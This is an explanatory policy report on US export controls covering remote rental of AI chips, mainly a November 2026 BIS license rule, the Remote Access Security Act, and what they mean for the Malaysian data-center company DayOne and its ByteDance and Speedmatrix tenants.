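Nobody in the debate mentioned DayOne, GDS or even Malaysia. The sponsors were arguing about a gap in the law that applied to data centers everywhere outside the US. DayOne became associated with the issue mostly through press coverage of the region.

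The bill passed its House committee 51–0, and the full House approved it 369–22 on January 12, 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, an entry on the bill-tracking site The Lobby. The House Select Committee on China welcomed the vote, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In November, Moolenaar also welcomed the remote-access rule that BIS had written under existing law, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

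Congress was also considering chip controls in the annual defense bill, which lawmakers often use for measures that might not pass alone. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a July push to add three measures aimed at China. The proposals that summer were the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported chips are; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China; and the Match Act, which would press allies to adopt US limits on chipmaking equipment. Location checks could reveal that a chip had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but they would not detect remote use from Shenzhen. In early December, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

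### The case for allowing rental

Some people who support limits on chip sales to China see renting as the safer option. A chip that has reached China can't be recovered, but a cloud company can check its customers, keep records of what they use, and cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, made a general version of this argument, proposing that governments use computing providers to help regulate AI.

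This works only if the provider knows who its customer is and has a reason to care. In the hard-drive case, the data center suggested that its Chinese customer register a Malaysian company to attract less attention. DayOne, as a landlord, may know even less about who is using its tenants' servers. Cutting off a customer can't undo training the customer has already finished, because the engineers take the model home. The argument is much stronger for a large American cloud company that reports to BIS than for a small neocloud in Malaysia.

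A related argument is that renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the US should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. Renting could do the same, since the engineers would still be writing software for Nvidia chips. Supporters of the bill replied that Chinese companies use this access to compete with American ones. Renting can have both effects. Dependence gives the US some power over Chinese developers, but the US can use that power only by threatening to end the access, and each new model they train in the meantime leaves them with less to lose.

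Nvidia and other American companies have long warned that bans push customers toward Chinese chips. If ByteDance can't rent Nvidia chips in Johor, it may order more from Huawei, which could use the money to improve its products. But China's government was already urging companies to buy Chinese chips in 2025, while the US still allowed rentals. Chinese developers would not have flown suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia if they could easily have bought enough good chips at home. In the short run, a ban would probably have taken away computing they couldn't fully replace. The warning becomes more convincing as Chinese chip production grows.

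The cost to Malaysia would be more immediate. Much of the country's data center industry seems to depend on Chinese customers, as DayOne does on ByteDance, and banks have lent billions of dollars against those customers' leases. American tenants could take some of the space, and controls on AI chips would not stop ByteDance from storing videos on ordinary servers. But new tenants might not need the same amount of capacity in the same places, and they could bargain harder knowing that the owners needed to fill the space quickly.

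The hardest objection for supporters to answer arose from the US government's own policy. On January 15, 2026, three days after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule allowing case-by-case licenses for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided they had a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. If a Chinese company could get permission to install H200s in Beijing, it is difficult to see why it should never be allowed to rent weaker H100s in Johor.

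The US could still apply Huizenga's principle consistently by requiring a company to get the same license to rent a chip as to buy it. BIS could then have approved some H200 rentals while refusing access to the newer B300, which is too powerful to qualify for the case-by-case policy. But this would mean licensing remote access, and much of the political language was about ending it.

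## What does the November 2026 rule require, and what has it changed for DayOne?

The remote-access rule requires licenses for large-scale use of AI chips abroad by Chinese companies, but it doesn't ban that use. BIS reviews applications case by case. It issued the rule under the 2018 law, without the new powers in the Remote Access Security Act.

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on November 12, 2026 that the rule was nearly ready. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day, amid a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The rule was already in preparation, though the scandal may have affected its timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues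 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS itself writes export controls.

### When a company needs a license

Like earlier controls, the rule regulates deliveries of chips, but whether a supplier needs a license can now depend on who will use the chips as well as who receives them. A supplier needs one if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Companies count as Chinese under the usual headquarters test, and the rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not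 asking about the data center's customers.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. If a data center in Johor starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, someone needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the owner or operator of the data center, "or other party making the transfer", responsible for getting it. It is unclear who that would be at a DayOne campus. A neocloud that owns the servers and chooses the customers seems the natural applicant, but DayOne owns and operates the building.

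Operators can't get around the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as one system, for example by sharing computing jobs and keeping copies of the same data. This could matter to DayOne, which markets Singapore, Johor and Batam as one regional platform. A tenant that runs its servers in Johor and Batam as one system might have to count them together, though the marketing alone wouldn't link the sites.

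The rule also appears to close a gap in the House bill, which did not cover Chinese engineers who flew to the data center. BIS's summary also refers to computing supplied remotely, but it describes the license requirement as covering "direct or indirect access" for a Chinese company, which would seem to include engineers at the data center.

The rule took effect on publication, on November 19, 2026, not 90 days later as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported. Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Public comments close on January 19, 2027. Whether the rule affects a data center depends on where its customers have their headquarters. A summary published with Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*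 (2026) incorrectly placed the affected data centers themselves in the embargoed countries.

Existing providers have to obtain a license by the February deadline, so applying in time may not be enough if BIS is slow. BIS says those that miss it "face future export restrictions". That threat is weak for a neocloud that already has all the chips it wants, but much stronger for companies planning to fill the 1,328 megawatts that DayOne had under construction in September.

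### The separate requirement for Malaysia and its neighbors

A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The list includes every Southeast Asian country where DayOne has data centers.

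This license requirement excludes chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier reports the transactions. Oracle, reportedly DayOne's second-largest customer, could therefore keep adding servers in Johor for itself or for American customers without this license. A Singaporean or Malaysian neocloud adding servers there would need one. Oracle would still need a license under the first part of the rule if it knowingly rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

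It is less clear whether the exclusion covers DayOne's Batam project. Firmus, which plans to install the chips, is Australian, but the main user will reportedly be Meta. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering either the company that finally receives the chips or their end user, so the project might qualify if BIS accepts Meta as the end user.

The rule also removes most of the AI diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. Malaysia no longer has a formal numerical cap, and a Chinese company that trains a large closed model there no longer risks needing a license to transfer the weights to China. BIS now tries to control the computing before training begins.

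### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

At about 15,800 TPP each, roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold, which is 95 servers with eight chips each. That is tiny for a DayOne campus. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings of the second phase at Nusajaya works out to 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, enough chips to reach the threshold would need only 1.1 megawatts.

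| Example | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive case, if the chips were A100s | 11.98 million | Just below |
| Hard-drive case, if the chips were H100s | 38 million | 3 times |
| Speedmatrix's 18 MW, if full of AI servers | 194 million | 16 times |
| Nusajaya, Epoch AI's estimate | 9.2 billion | 770 times |

The two rows for the hard-drive case assume eight chips in each of the 300 servers. If the chips were A100s, an older Nvidia model with a TPP of 4,992, the developer could rent the same servers today and stay about 20,000 TPP under the limit, as long as the data center had no other large Chinese customers.

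Only computing for Chinese companies counts toward the limit, so the Nusajaya figure, which measures the size of the campus, can't be used to work out how far any tenant is over it. Still, ByteDance has committed to roughly 557 megawatts in Malaysia and Thailand, and it would reach the limit if it used even 0.2% of that for AI chips at a single site.

The threshold is also far lower than the one in the diffusion rule, which restricted remote training only for models that required at least 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform that many calculations. The new rule covers computing capacity whether the customer uses it to train models or only to run them.

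### The exception for recommender systems

With a threshold this low, the exception for commercial recommender systems may matter more to DayOne than any other part of the rule. BIS cites the systems used by online retailers and social media companies as examples, and reasons that such systems don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance runs both kinds of business. In *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, an article on the Chinese technology news site DoNews, 杨亮 (2026) reports that ByteDance booked its 838 megawatts with DayOne for video and e-commerce.

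On the most favorable reading for DayOne, much of what ByteDance does in its data centers needs no license under the first part of the rule. The rule doesn't cover the ordinary servers that store and stream video. The chips used to recommend TikTok videos and TikTok Shop products would fall under the exception. A data center that did only these kinds of work for ByteDance could keep operating after February 17.

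But the exception depends on how the chips are used, and the same chips can do other things. ByteDance could run recommendations on a cluster during the day and train a language model on it at night. The training would need a license if it used enough chips, but a landlord that supplies power and cooling would be unlikely to notice. The company that owns the servers could see more, but might still struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart, because some recent recommender systems use the same type of neural network as chatbots. A chatbot or video generator inside the TikTok app would be even harder to describe as a recommender.

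The exception also doesn't remove the separate license requirement for bringing chips into Malaysia. A neocloud from outside the US would need a license to import more chips for TikTok's recommendations, even though using them for that purpose would not require one. So ByteDance could keep its existing recommender systems in Johor but still have trouble expanding them.

BIS keeps license applications confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether ByteDance or any of its suppliers has applied for one. The review policies suggest that renting advanced chips is now easier than buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened a way to sell H200s to China, kept a presumption of denial for deliveries to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia that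 wants to own advanced chips should therefore expect a refusal. A neocloud that wants to rent ByteDance the same chips gets a case-by-case review under the remote-access rule, although BIS could still refuse most applications.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule contains the statements about past deployments that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, although BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which might suggest that it extends to activity that was previously allowed. The statements matter to DayOne because US export law also bars companies from storing, servicing or financing an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. If a tenant's servers needed a license years ago and didn't have one, its landlord and the landlord's banks could also face legal trouble.

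The law firm Wiley says in a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that renting was generally legal before the rule. It notes that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its earlier opinion that the export rules did not cover cloud computing. Wiley concludes that US controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. It thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position but does not completely overturn it.

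The best argument against Wiley's account depends on the word "for". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* dates the requirement for companies with a Chinese parent to November 2023 and describes it as covering chips destined "to or for" such a company. If a neocloud bought 2,000 H100s because ByteDance had already agreed to rent all of them for five years, BIS could argue that the chips were for ByteDance from the start. That argument is much less plausible for a provider with hundreds of customers that happened to rent some spare servers to a Chinese startup. Wiley's account is more convincing for ordinary cloud services, but it doesn't fully settle the case of a cluster built for one Chinese customer.

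BIS had offered some relief in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries. Until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using, storing or servicing chips (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS didn't define the term. The 90-day period in the new rule also suggests that BIS would rather license existing services than treat them all as past violations, although it doesn't guarantee that BIS won't pursue those violations.

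### DayOne's break with Speedmatrix

The first visible change at DayOne was its move to drop one of its smaller tenants, Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed. BIS put both companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. DayOne began telling its lenders the next day that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, and said it would formally end the relationship within 90 days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026).

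Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant earlier in 2026. DayOne waited to act until Megaspeed was blacklisted, about two years after US investigators began looking into the company.

The Entity List doesn't by itself forbid leasing a room to a company on it. But a landlord that keeps a listed tenant has to worry about servicing the tenant's equipment and about banks that don't want to finance the building. Losing the tenant costs DayOne little, because the tenant's 18 megawatts are less than 2% of the capacity customers were paying for in October.

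Speedmatrix brings its own servers, so ending the lease raises the bigger question of where they will go. Selling them to another Malaysian neocloud would count as a transfer and require a US license, and shipping them abroad would also require a Malaysian permit. These checks work only if the owner follows the rules. Investigators were already unsure where some of Megaspeed's chips had gone, and chips are easier to lose track of while they are being moved.

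### The shelved share offering

DayOne's US share offering is also on hold. Reuters reported the filing in October. On November 9, a week before BIS released the rule, 智东西 reported that DayOne planned to list on Nasdaq before the end of the year. The company hoped to raise up to about US$5 billion at a valuation of around US$20 billion.

The first sign of trouble in the November coverage came on November 10, when 杨亮 wrote that market conditions were difficult for AI infrastructure companies trying to go public. In December, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reported that DayOne had put its offering on hold and ended its contracts with Speedmatrix.

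Megaspeed alone can't explain the decision to delay the offering, because the Speedmatrix lease is too small. The weak market is a plausible reason, and it came first. The rule must have made the offering harder to sell, because investors would now want to know whether the customer behind 69% of DayOne's revenue needs licenses and whether it will get them. DayOne can't answer that until BIS has ruled on any applications and shown how it interprets the recommender exception. Any estimate of how much each factor contributed to the delay would be a guess.

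DayOne can probably afford to wait for a while. If it kept spending on land, buildings and equipment as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, US$5 billion would last less than ten months. It had already raised large sums from private investors and banks, and under its take-or-pay contracts a refused license wouldn't immediately stop the rent. That protection is worth more with ByteDance than with a small neocloud, which might go bankrupt if it lost its Chinese customers.

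### Early reactions

John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, while Beijing denounced the US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in November.

Malaysia's trade ministry has talked mainly about smuggling, which it says it is working with Singapore and the US to stop. Stopping smuggling would address only part of what the US now wants, because the rule also applies to chips that never leave Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. Without a disclosure requirement for data centers, Malaysia would struggle to show that it isn't one of them.

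Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, the capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of complying with it. The doubt about the choice of countries has some merit, because C4ADS traced smuggled chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and only Malaysia is on the list. BIS can add countries later, and the license requirement for serving Chinese customers already applies everywhere, but smugglers may choose a country with fewer checks.

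Enforcing the threshold will be harder still. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, using a different local subsidiary each time. This would work well for running a chatbot, since each site can answer its own users, but much less well for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The rule may therefore slow the training of models more than their everyday use, even if evasion is common.

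The most specific prediction so far is that the gap between major releases from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, will double to a year or more if the company loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips. Moonshot itself expects this, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Supporters of the rule can take this as evidence that renting Nvidia chips overseas mattered a great deal and that Chinese chips can't yet replace them. But Moonshot might not lose all access, since it could still rent below the threshold and BIS might approve some licenses.
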